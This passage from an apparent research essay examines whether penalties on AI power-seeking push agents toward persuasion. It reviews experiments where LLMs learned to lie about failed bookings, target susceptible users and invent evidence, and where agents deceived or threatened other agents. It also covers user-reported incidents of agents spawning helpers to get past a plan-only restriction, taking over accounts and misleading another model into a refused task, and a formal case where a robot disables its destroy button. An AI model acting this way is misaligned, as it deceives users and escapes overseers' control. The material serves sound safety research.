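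The honesty rule did little to limit this power. When two options are both defensible, an agent can make an honest case for either, so it can choose the outcome by choosing which case to make. A barrister also argues for one side, but the judge knows which side that is. The analysts didn't know their agent had a side. It could describe the data honestly without telling them this, though knowing it would have made them more careful.

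The most useful way to distinguish advice from seeking influence seems to be by the agent's purpose in choosing its messages. An agent gives advice if it chooses the message that best helps the analyst decide, including the case for the other option when that case is good, and it seeks influence if it chooses the message to produce a particular decision. By this test, the agents in the trial sought influence over particular decisions because the hidden prompt told them to. That doesn't show that Claude has any tendency to seek influence without such a prompt.

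This distinction is hard to use in a penalty, because either sort of adviser could write the same paragraph in favour of yield per hectare. Penalizing every change in a user's decisions discourages good advice along with bad, as does a fixed limit on how far a message may shift behaviour. A penalty on false statements alone would not have applied to the agents in the farm trial if they kept to their instructions.

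### What a resource penalty would have recorded

A penalty on money, permissions and compute would have been zero, however large λ was. The agent received no payment for winning an argument and needed no new access to files or accounts. It wrote a few extra sentences to make its case, but acquired no computing capacity. The penalty would have been the same whether it persuaded none of the analysts or all of them.

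AUP's penalty could in principle cover more, because a designer could include an auxiliary goal such as getting the cooperative to expand the programme. An argument that changed an analyst's choice of method could then change the agent's ability to pursue that goal. But the designer would have to think of the goal in advance, and with 30 random goals defined over files and accounts, the argument might not change the penalty at all.

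The experiment included no penalty for acquiring power, so it can't show that one causes an agent to persuade more. The agents pushed their preferences because of a hidden prompt, and presumably would have done so whether or not their training had discouraged them from acquiring resources. The shared habits that Zhang and Coston found aren't evidence of a penalty either, since a model could learn to predict recorded outcomes from ordinary examples of data analysis. The 72-point shift does show how much an agent could gain if a penalty ever pushed it towards persuasion, even with only an hour and only honest arguments.

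## Models trained on approval while manipulation is filtered out

The agents in the farm trial argued for a side because they had hidden instructions to do so. In two other experiments, researchers trained language models by rewarding them for winning people over, and tried to stop them from using manipulation to earn the reward. These seem to be the closest published tests of displacement, although the researchers were trying to suppress dishonest and coercive persuasion, not the acquisition of resources.

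### Training on simulated users

The older experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), used models that are now well out of date. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies with a thumbs up more likely and replies with a thumbs down less likely. The updated model held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising.

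There were four settings. In therapy-talk, a user describes a temptation such as gambling or drugs and approves of replies that encourage it. In action-advice, a user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time. In political-questions, the question's wording reveals the user's politics. In booking-assistance, the model tries to book a ticket with a tool that always fails, and the user can't see the failure.

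With no filter, the model learned harmful behaviour in all four settings within a few rounds. It praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medicine from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets, and told her how to keep anyone from noticing. In booking-assistance, users tended to give low ratings when the model admitted a booking error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, try to talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if the booking tool had never run. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

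### When only 2 percent of users are susceptible

Few real people would approve of being encouraged to take drugs, so the team reran the therapy-talk experiment with users who mostly did not reward harmful replies. Even when only 2 percent of users did, the model learned to give them harmful replies and everyone else normal ones.

In that run, notes about each user hinted at who was gullible, but the model didn't need such an obvious hint. In follow-up runs, half the users were susceptible. When the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster. When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to tell them apart as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of conversations with the others.

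An invented example shows why the group's size matters so little. Suppose sound advice earns a rating of 5 from everyone, while a harmful reply earns 9 from susceptible users and 2 from the rest. If 2 percent of users are susceptible and the model can't identify them, harmful replies average 2.14 and training discourages them. Training would favor harmful replies only if more than about 43 percent of users were susceptible. If the model can identify susceptible users, training rewards harmful replies to them, however few they are. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13 percent chance of seeing no susceptible users.

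The model behaved well with the other users because they gave harmful replies low ratings. Its harmful replies appear only where a reviewer is unlikely to look, which looks like concealment, but there was no monitor in these runs for the model to avoid.

The manipulation was also rewarded within one or two replies, whereas Oberman's adviser gets its reward only later. When Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, the training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

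### Safety data and AI judges

The first remedy was to mix standard safety data, pairs of replies that people had compared for harmlessness, into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the training data. In therapy-talk, it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, but the model still encouraged its users' harmful ideas. This isn't displacement, because the harmful behaviour continued in its original form and the tests did not detect it.

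The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to read the conversations and veto harmful ones, so that training would not reinforce them. The team tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a harm score from 1 to 5 with a veto above 2. Another version also penalized vetoed replies by using them as thumbs-down examples. The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best.

In therapy-talk and political-questions, the model learned to produce harmful conversations even though the judge recognised most of them. In a post of the same title, the team reports that the share of therapy-talk conversations vetoed eventually reached almost 100 percent. They think the model extrapolated from the conversations the judge let through. If a reply with a harm score of 1.8 gets a better rating than one with a score of 1.2, training pushes the model towards more harm, and nothing makes it stop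 at the veto threshold of 2. The filtering was imperfect, but the behaviour was familiar and visible, and the same judge could have blocked most of it once the model was in use.

Action-advice is harder to classify. The model learned to play down risks so that users would go ahead, and the judge often failed to flag this as harmful. The judge may be bad at detecting this kind of harm, or the filter may have trained the model to nudge users in ways the judge doesn't detect, which would be concealment. To find out, the team could have people identify harmful conversations from models trained with and without the filter, then run the judge on those conversations. If the judge missed a larger share of the ones from the model trained with the filter, the filter would have trained the model to evade the judge.

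### From lying about a booking to discouraging the trip

In the booking-assistance task, the filter stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to raise doubts about the trip, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The judge did not filter out these responses, even though it could see the failed tool call and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

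This is the best candidate for displacement in either experiment. The filtered and unfiltered runs had the same simulated users and ratings, so the filter is the likely cause of the difference. The way the team chose examples for KTO may help explain this. In most runs, it sampled 160 conversations per environment in each round and used ten as thumbs-up examples. If successful lies take all ten places, training never reinforces nudging, but nudges can take those places if the judge removes the lies before the ranking. Lying and nudging would then compete for a fixed number of places, much as acquisition and persuasion compete to meet a shared need in the two-channel example.

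Whether the nudging counts as displacement depends on what the penalized channel was. If it was false statements, the filter moved the model into a different channel. If it was hiding the failed booking, as the judge's instructions suggest, the model was still hiding the failure in a way that was harder to see, which is concealment.

A stricter judge could separate the two by vetoing every reply that left out the error. If the model then admitted the failure and still tried to talk the user out of the trip, it would have replaced deception with persuasion. If the discouragement stopped, the model had probably used it only to hide the error.

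The change could matter to users under either description. Williams and colleagues point out that users would probably discover a false booking confirmation eventually, but a user who has given up on the trip has no reason to check the booking.

### Prosecutors at the Old Bailey

The second experiment, from October 2026, rewarded a model almost entirely for persuasion. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small language model, Qwen3 with 4 or 8 billion parameters, played the prosecutor. A larger model played a juror, who stated a probability of guilt after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability over the three rounds, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The starting probability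 was 0.5 for a neutral juror and 0.1 for a stubborn one.

The researchers trained on 1,121 cases and kept 100 for testing. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so an AI judge could check the prosecutor's claims against it. The judge also looked for 42 persuasion strategies, of which the researchers classed 31 as aligned and 11 as misaligned. Four of the misaligned strategies distort the facts, for example by inventing evidence or misrepresenting real evidence. The other seven are coercive and include threats, posing as an authority and "belief coercion", or telling the juror what probability or verdict to reach.

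After 100 training steps, both models raised the stubborn juror's belief by 0.86, up from 0.49 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.37 for the 8-billion one. The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25 percent. Against the stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about one a game to more than six. With the 4-billion model, nearly every game against that juror contained false information, compared with 73 percent against the neutral juror. Misrepresentation and belief coercion also rose sharply. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, the trained prosecutor produced a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a public house, neither of which was on the evidence list.

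The behaviour also appeared in two settings the models had not trained on. In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient. Both models invented more claims in these settings after training than before, and the 8-billion-parameter model invented more than twice as many.

The game made lying easier for the prosecutor, because the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. A juror who could ask to see the confession would have rewarded the prosecutor less for inventing one. The sixfold increase is therefore specific to this game, though people who trust an adviser and can't check its claims are in a similar position.

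Honest argument also seemed to work. Wei and colleagues measured which strategies were associated with larger shifts in belief across 8,800 games, adjusting for the difficulty of the case, the prompt and the model. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest associations, but logical appeals and anchoring, both permitted, were also associated with larger shifts. These are correlations, so they don't show how much each strategy would shift beliefs by itself.

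### Penalizing eleven strategies

Wei and colleagues first gave the prosecutor a prompt that defined all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. For some models they added training on 614 example games without any misaligned strategies, generated either by the same model or by GPT-5.4-mini. Finally, they subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy the judge found in a game. These are the reported reductions in misaligned strategies per game:

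| Remedy | Stage | 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with rules | before reinforcement learning | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Prompt and the model's own clean examples | before reinforcement learning | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Prompt and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | before reinforcement learning | 45.1% | 16.4% |
| Prompt and penalty | after 200 steps | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| Prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and penalty | after 200 steps | 72.1% | 60.5% |

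The improvements in the first three rows did not last once the team trained those models for persuasion without the penalty. The models quickly returned to misaligned strategies, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better. In one game, the prosecutor listed the forbidden strategies in its reasoning and said it would avoid them, then invented a dated threatening letter.

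The penalty had a lasting effect but made the models less persuasive. With the prompt and penalty, the shift in the juror's belief grew by only 27.3 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model and 26.0 percent for the 8-billion-parameter one. If those increases are relative to the original shifts of 0.49 and 0.37, the final shifts were about 0.62 and 0.47, compared with 0.86 without the penalty. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples raised the increases to 31.0 and 48.5 percent.

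Coercion fell more than distortion, which may be partly due to the form of the penalty. The judge gives a yes or no for each strategy, so the first invented exhibit reduces the reward by 0.3 and any others add no further penalty. For example, with made-up figures, an honest case might raise a stubborn juror's probability from 0.10 to 0.60 and earn 0.50. An invented confession that raises it to 0.95 would earn 0.85 − 0.30, or 0.55, which is more than the honest case. Also telling the juror what to believe might raise the probability to 0.97, but a second penalty would reduce the reward to 0.27. An agent facing these rewards would give up coercion and keep inventing evidence.

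If real training works like this, a penalized model could use fewer kinds of misconduct but use one kind more often. The totals in the table would not show that increase because they count strategies, not claims. A better check would be to count invented claims per game with and without the penalty.

Another possibility is that the prosecutor doesn't know it is inventing evidence. Wei and colleagues showed the models claims that the judge had marked as fabricated and asked whether they were true. The models made more mistakes as training went on, and more when they had to answer while playing the prosecutor. The team then taught them to recognise fabrications almost perfectly, but without a penalty the models still used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

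### What replaced the misaligned strategies

The penalty covered 11 misaligned strategies in two broad groups, distortion and coercion. The models used both less under the penalty, so there is no sign that they shifted from one group to the other. Both also fell in the house-viewing and nutrition settings, where the models had not trained, so the restraint carried over to new settings. Because the penalty covered all 11 strategies, these results don't show that penalizing some strategies also reduces unpenalized ones.

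The penalized models used fewer misaligned strategies but were more persuasive than before training, so they must have been doing something else more often or more skilfully. That would have to be one or more of the 31 permitted strategies, or something the judge doesn't look for. Better logical arguments would be what Wei and colleagues wanted. But the permitted list also includes time pressure, appeals to guilt and fear, and priming, which uses small cues to influence people, often without their awareness. A rise in those strategies would be displacement that many principals would object to.

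Wei and colleagues don't report how often the penalized models used each permitted strategy, so their results don't show whether the penalty changed how often models used them. Finding out would require comparing all 31 rates between models trained with and without the penalty, starting from the same model and training for the same number of steps. The published breakdown compares models trained for 200 steps with the penalty to models trained for 100 steps without it.

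The transcripts contain one possible example of uncounted influence. In the bag case, a penalized 4-billion-parameter model that had also learned from GPT-5.4-mini's examples raised the juror's belief from 0.10 to 0.82 in two rounds without inventing a note or video. In those rounds it left out Mrs Ackerman's testimony that she had carried the bag into the front room herself. That testimony complicates the case against her husband's co-defendant. Leaving out evidence isn't one of the 42 strategies, and the rules let the prosecutor choose what to present. But the model trained without the penalty also left this testimony out of its first two arguments, so the penalty doesn't seem to have caused the omission.

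Concealment is also possible, because the same judge applied the penalty and measured the results. A prosecutor that learned to fabricate in ways this judge overlooks would appear to have improved. Wei and colleagues had people review the judge's verdicts on 30 games, and the reviewers agreed with the judge 95 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.81. That supports the judge's reliability, but the reviewers could already see its verdicts, and the penalized games came from step 100, not step 200. A stronger check would have people look for misconduct in the final games without seeing the judge's verdicts.

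### Why the step to power penalties is an inference

The filters and penalties in both experiments targeted manipulation. None of the models could gain money, permissions or compute, so the results can't show whether a penalty on acquiring those things would increase persuasion.

Displacement is probably easiest in cases like the booking one, where the model can either lie or nudge to get a better rating from the same user in the same reply. The result carries over to power penalties only if acquiring power and persuading people are also mainly substitutes for each other.

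The pressure to influence people was also unusually direct. Wei and colleagues' game rewarded models for changing someone's mind, while an agent that manages a calendar or writes software is usually rewarded for finishing the task, and influencing people is at most a way to do that. Such an agent might do the task less well under a penalty, without trying to influence anyone. Even Wei and colleagues' models, which were trained to persuade, lost much of their persuasiveness under the penalty.

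## Language-model agents that act through other agents

An agent can get something done by persuading another AI agent instead of a person, or by starting an agent of its own, as Armstrong's gridworld agent did to keep its measured ability constant. A penalty on what the first agent holds would be zero in both cases. Language models can now do both, though the evidence is stronger for persuasion between agents, which a large controlled experiment has tested. Reports of agents starting other agents come mostly from social media.

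### How far one agent can move another

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, paired six language models as influencers with three as targets, for 18 pairings. In three of their settings, the target is a reviewer that should reject what the influencer submits: a software feature that breaks EU data-protection rules, flawed code, or a research report that departs from its preregistered plan. The reviewer can check the relevant documents itself. In another setting, two agents negotiate a meeting time for the people they represent.

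The researchers told the influencer either to follow the normal process or to get its way by persuasion, deception or threats. They needed 50,400 conversations to run each combination of seven scenarios, 18 pairings and four instructions 100 times. They collected over 52,000 usable transcripts.

Reviewers approved about 8 percent of requests when the influencer followed the normal process. The other instructions changed the approval rate by these amounts, in percentage points:

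| Setting | Persuade | Deceive | Threaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-protection review | +16 | +37 | no detectable change |
| Code review | +27 | +31 | +14 |
| Research-report review | +10 | +14 | +9 |
| All three | +19 | +31 | +6 |

Some of the increase may come from repeated attempts rather than influence. A normal run ended at the reviewer's first decision, but in the other runs a rejected influencer could try again, sending up to four messages in all, which gave the reviewer more chances to approve. Extra chances don't seem to add much in the data-protection setting, because the threatening influencers had them too and approvals did not rise. Their effect is harder to rule out in the other two settings.

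The persuasion column also doesn't measure honest argument, because 57 percent of the persuasion transcripts from the three review settings contained a false claim, even though the instructions forbade inventing facts. In the farm trial, by contrast, the agents had sound arguments for either side.

### Differences between pairings and settings

The effect of deception varied widely around the averages, depending as much on the setting as on the pair of models. In the data-protection review, Gemini 3.1 Pro's deception raised approvals by 85 points when the reviewer was Gemma 4 and lowered them by 10 when it was Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4's attempts to deceive Sonnet 4.6 raised approvals by 7 points in the data-protection review, which could be chance, and by 63 in the code review.

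Sonnet 4.6 had almost no persuasive effect as an influencer in the data-protection review, but it was among the strongest influencers in a separate experiment. In that experiment, two agents worked on a research problem and shared a forum, and one secretly aimed to steer the other towards an unproductive line of work. Sonnet 4.6 raised the share of runs in which its partner changed direction by 47 to 62 percentage points, depending on the partner, compared with an average of 21 across all pairings. GPT-5.4 mini had no effect on two of its three partners and at most a slight effect on the third.

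Part of this comes from how willing the models are to make threats. Sonnet 4.6 refused 95 percent of the time when told to threaten, so its results are weak evidence of how well its threats would work. Small differences between pairings may also be noise, since with 100 runs of each version, the smallest effect that can be reliably detected in a single pairing is about 13 to 25 points.

In the scheduling negotiations, persuasion didn't improve the influencer's average result over negotiating fairly. Influencers told to persuade got their preferred slot in 36 percent of runs, up from 3 percent when they negotiated fairly, but 35 percent of those runs ended with no meeting at all, often because the influencer turned down a compromise. With deception, influencers got their preferred slot in 70 percent of runs, and only 13 percent ended without a deal.

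These results show that agents can influence other agents, but not how often they would do so unprompted, because the researchers told the influencers to press their targets. No agent in the study was under a power penalty. If a penalty did push agents towards influencing each other, its effect would depend heavily on which models they interacted with. A company that tested its agent against Sonnet 4.6 in data-protection reviews might conclude that the agent couldn't gain influence this way, then deploy it alongside Gemma 4, which was easier to influence.

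### Incidents that users posted online

Most of the public evidence on agents that start other agents comes from users. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected it in *Scheming in the wild* for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of the AI's developers or users, but they also counted behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned.

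The study began with 3.4 million posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, used a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored these from 0 to 9 on the strength of their evidence. A total of 895 posts scored at least 5, meaning clear evidence, such as a screenshot, of behaviour more likely to be scheming than an ordinary error. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

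One case is close to Armstrong's example. A Gemini agent was in a plan-only mode, in which it could propose code changes but not make them. It reportedly started a second agent that had write permission, and the second agent made the changes.

This case may be the closest thing to displacement outside a laboratory. Without the restriction, the agent could presumably have edited the code itself and not needed a helper. But the restriction was a tool setting, not a penalty in training, and the account rests on a user's post. Coding tools often let agents start helpers for routine reasons, so the agent may have handed over the work for reasons unrelated to the restriction. In that case the fault would be in the tool, which let the helper have more access than the agent that started it.

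In other incidents, an agent created and launched another one without asking, apparently because it had too much work. Another lost access to Discord, a chat service, and took over a different agent's account to keep posting. Claude Code used a false reason to get Gemini to transcribe a video that Gemini had refused to transcribe. An agent that published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its code received the highest score, an 8. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute also reported that agents in its tests had pressured a real person online.

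### What the posts cannot show

The OECD incident monitor entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) summarises the study as documenting nearly 700 real-world cases, which is firmer than the evidence supports. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the minimum score of 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. Someone could have doctored a screenshot or misunderstood a malfunction. When two experts scored 52 posts by hand, Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus slightly more than they agreed with each other. That supports the scoring but doesn't show that the posts are authentic, because a fake screenshot could mislead both the model and the experts.

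The method can't show how common the behaviour is, because nobody knows how many conversations took place without incident. It also misses users who post elsewhere, can't share their employer's data or don't notice the behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number is almost certainly higher than their count. Their monthly count rose from 65 to 319 over the period, while the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only by a factor of 1.7. More misbehaviour could explain this, but so could more people using agents, or users getting better at documenting what they see.

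Later figures leave the trend unclear. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents for July 2026, nearly twice the June figure. That implies June had about half as many as the month to 12 March, so either the number fell sharply in the spring or the two counts use different rules.

The study provides even less evidence about displacement. Users are unlikely to post in alarm about an agent that stops at a restriction and tells them. The collection therefore includes agents that got around their restrictions but almost none that respected them, so it can't show whether restricting an agent makes it more likely to start a helper.

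A smaller catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, rates each case separately for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how far it hid what it did. In 25 of its 44 incidents, the agent did both. The separate ratings make it easier to distinguish an agent that openly starts a helper from one that conceals it, but this catalogue too leaves out agents that stopped, because it lists only incidents.

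### Three ways to count delegated power

Suppose a coding agent has permission to read a company's code and comment on it. It starts a helper that has the same permissions and can also change code, run tests and publish releases. If the company counts only the coding agent's own permissions, the agent has gained nothing. The company could also count what agents started by the coding agent can do, or include agents it persuades as well.

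Which permissions the penalty counts affects what the agent does. Suppose the agent has to fix a bug and publish the fix, which takes five permissions, and it has two of them. It can write up the fix for a person to apply, which needs no new permissions, or request the three it lacks. It can also start the helper, or persuade another team's agent that already has all five to do the job. The penalty subtracts 2 points of reward for each added permission, and for now it counts only the three that are new to the agent. The task rewards in this example are invented.

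| Plan | No penalty | Counts own permissions | Also counts agents it starts | Also counts agents it persuades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write up the fix | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Request three permissions | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Start the helper | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Persuade the other team's agent | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

Without a penalty, the agent asks for the permissions, and the company can see and refuse the request. If the penalty counts only the agent's own permissions, the agent starts the helper instead. If the penalty also counts agents it starts, the agent persuades the other team's agent. Both changes are displacement, because the penalty causes them. The agent writes up the fix only under the broadest count. That plan is the least useful to the company, but it adds no power.

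The broadest count seems best in this table, but it is also the hardest to apply. A list of accounts shows what the agent holds, but someone has to decide how much other agents should add to its penalty.

### Charging for agents it starts

The helper has five permissions, but only three are new. Penalizing all five reduces the plan's score from 3 to −1. It also discourages harmless delegation, since an agent that starts a helper with exactly its own two permissions would be penalized for both. Penalizing only new permissions can miss gains in influence. The overloaded agent that launched a second one may have gained no new permission, but two agents can do more work at once than one.

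It also matters who set the helper's permissions. If the agent asked for a helper and the company's system gives every helper the same five permissions, the agent would be penalized for the system's default settings. A designer might penalize it only for the permissions it requested, but then an agent that knew the defaults could get all five without a penalty by requesting none.

Penalizing an agent for everything its helper can do, whether or not the helper takes orders, removes the advantage that Armstrong's agent gained by giving up control of its subagent. But the designer still has to define what counts as a started agent. In one incident collected by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, a Gemini agent edited an automated workflow's settings to raise its own access from read to write. The workflow isn't an agent in the usual sense, though it can act on an agent's behalf. The agent that took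 over a Discord account had neither started nor persuaded the agent that owned the account, and access records would show the permission under the owner's name.

Helpers can also start their own helpers. If the first helper launches two more with five permissions each, the penalty might count three, five or fifteen permissions against the original agent. Counting only the helpers the agent started itself gives it an incentive to leave further expansion to them, but counting every generation penalizes it for choices a helper made days later, including ones it couldn't have predicted.

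### Charging for agents it persuades

The table counts all three of the other agent's extra permissions against the first agent. But the other agent might have published the fix anyway, so a fairer penalty would count only the difference the persuasion made. Persuading the other agent scores lower than writing up the fix if the penalty counts more than half of the three permissions. At exactly half, persuasion scores 8 − 2 × 1.5 = 5, the same as writing up the fix.

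Smith and colleagues' averages can illustrate such a share. Approvals rose from 7.7 percent to about 26.6 percent when influencers tried to persuade, so roughly 71 percent of the approvals would not have happened otherwise. If the penalty counts 71 percent of the three permissions, the plan's score falls to 3.7 and the agent writes up the fix. When influencers made threats, approvals rose to about 13.4 percent, which gives a share of 43 percent and a score of 5.4, so the agent would still press the other agent. A penalty based on the difference made would therefore be smaller for a threat than for an argument, because threats worked less well.

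The researchers could calculate these shares only because they ran thousands of conversations with and without the influence. A company has one conversation, and the average effect is a poor guide to it because effects ranged from below zero to 85 points between pairings. Asking the persuaded agent why it agreed may not help. In approval messages written after threats, reviewers mentioned the threats or their costs in 71 sentences, but never as a reason to approve. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments may have convinced the reviewers on their own, or may have let them concede without appearing to.

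Penalties are even harder to assign when two agents persuade a third. Suppose two agents each ask the other team's agent to publish the fix, and either request would have been enough. The fix would still go out if either request were removed, so a penalty based on the difference each agent made is zero for both. Penalizing both in full counts the same three permissions twice.

The penalty would also apply to persuasion the company wants, such as convincing the other team's agent not to publish a release with a security flaw. Like a limit on how far a message may shift a person's behaviour, it would discourage good advice along with bad.

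## Alternatives to penalizing the agent's own gains

Every penalty described so far subtracts reward for something the agent gains, so a designer must decide which gains to count and, when other agents are involved, whose. Some researchers propose alternatives that avoid these decisions: rewarding an agent for the power that people keep, training it so that it gains nothing by influencing people, making it care little about large gains, or giving unwanted training pressure a harmless outlet. Each proposal still leaves an agent some ways to gain influence.

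### Rewarding the power that people keep

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by how many different goals the person could achieve. A robot lists goals that someone might have, such as reaching each square of a grid, and estimates the probability p that they would achieve each one if they tried. It doesn't guess which goal they actually have. The person's power, in bits, is

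W = log₂ (sum of p² over all possible goals)

Someone who can achieve any one of eight goals with certainty has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Squaring p favours reliability, so a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes at ½ each, gives log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

The robot adds up 2^(−W) over all the people and tries to keep the total small. Two people with 1 bit each give a total of ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot raises one of them to 5 bits and takes away the other's last choice, leaving them with 0 bits, the total becomes 1/32 + 1 = 1.03. This is worse, even though their bits now sum to 5 instead of 2. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula so that no gain for one person can make up for a loss like that.

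The researchers tested the idea on a small grid where a locked door separated a human from most of the squares. They rewarded the robot only for the human's power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The test covered only one human in one small world, and the researchers' other predictions come from calculations on toy situations.

The probabilities in the formula include the robot's help, so the measure counts what a person can do only with the robot as part of that person's power. Suppose a driver knows the way to four places and an assistant can guide them to eight. The driver's power rises from 2 bits to 3, and it is still 3 a year later if they have forgotten two of the routes. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan as though it might at some point start acting at random or even against people. If the assistant assumes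 a 10 percent chance of being useless on any trip, a driver who remembers four routes has log₂ (4 + 4 × 0.81) = 2.86 bits, and one who remembers two has 2.78. The assistant then has a slight reason to keep the driver in practice. At an assumed failure rate of 50 percent, the difference grows to about half a bit.

Reliance also affects whether people can switch the robot off. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives similar formulas from axioms and works through a case with a pause button and a destroy button. For most settings, the robot disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to press the buttons too often, or unless people have much more power with its help than without. The last condition gives an indispensable robot more reason to disable its pause button than one people could easily do without.

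The robot can also still influence what people believe. Suppose two neighbours would each help build a flood wall only if the other did, and the robot tells each that the other has already agreed. They build the wall, and both can now achieve more goals. Heitzig and Potham accept that their robot might mislead people about each other in this way. They aren't sure this is undesirable, since it would happen only when it increased total human power, but they suggest an extra term in the reward to discourage it. That term would penalize only one kind of influence, so it could miss others.

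### People the measure leaves out

An assistant that increases one person's power can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. It measures a person's empowerment by how much the result of their next three moves reveals about which moves they made. If every sequence of moves leads to the same result, the person has no empowerment.

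They trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither reward included a term for the bystander. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 generated layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
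|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

One assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there, so the assistant earned nothing by moving the box. The 96 percent came from assistants that repeatedly froze the bystander. Yang and colleagues think these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to infer. The other objective assumed that the bystander moved at random, which gave the assistant less reason to freeze anyone.

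These rates measure how often the bystander lost something, not how much, because the definition counts any loss. The comparison may also make the assistants in the last row look better than they are, since an assistant acting at random presumably froze the bystander sometimes too. The researchers add up empowerment over each episode, so late losses count, but each measurement covers only the next three moves and leaves out options that take longer to reach. The gap between 27 and 96 percent is still strong evidence that the choice of objective matters, because both figures use the same comparison.

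The assistants had no power penalty, so none of this is displacement. But the bystander is like an uncounted channel, because an assistant could use up the bystander's options without losing reward.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. Of the 106 layouts where the original objective had harmed the bystander, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. Heitzig and Potham's total would protect a bystander's last remaining choice more strongly than an equal-weight sum, but only if the robot's model included the bystander. An office assistant that books scarce meeting rooms affects people its designers may not have thought to include in its model.

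### Removing the reward for influencing people

Another approach is to change which consequences of its actions an agent gets credit for, without measuring power. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) explains this with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. For a system that recommends articles, one chain of arrows runs from the recommendation to the article on the screen to the reader's click. Another runs from the recommendation to the reader's tastes and then to later clicks, because a reader with narrow, predictable tastes is easier to please. An agent has an incentive to control something when a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward.

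A path-specific objective excludes from the reward any effect that recommendations have by changing the reader's tastes. The designer calculates the reward as if those tastes had developed as they would have under some default, such as random recommendations, so the system gets no reward for changing them.

The researchers call something like a reader's tastes "delicate" because it is hard to say what they should be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing them. Their simplest example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets 10. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as though the person stays on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long route. It does take the short route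 if the person falls into the river by accident.

That last detail separates this approach from attainable utility preservation. The agent loses nothing when the delicate part changes, so it has no reason to prevent or undo a change, but it can still cause changes as a side effect. In a simulated recommender, path-specific training slowed the drift in readers' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy. The drift continued because the simulated readers grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only where unintended influence does little harm, and they know of no general way to prove that.

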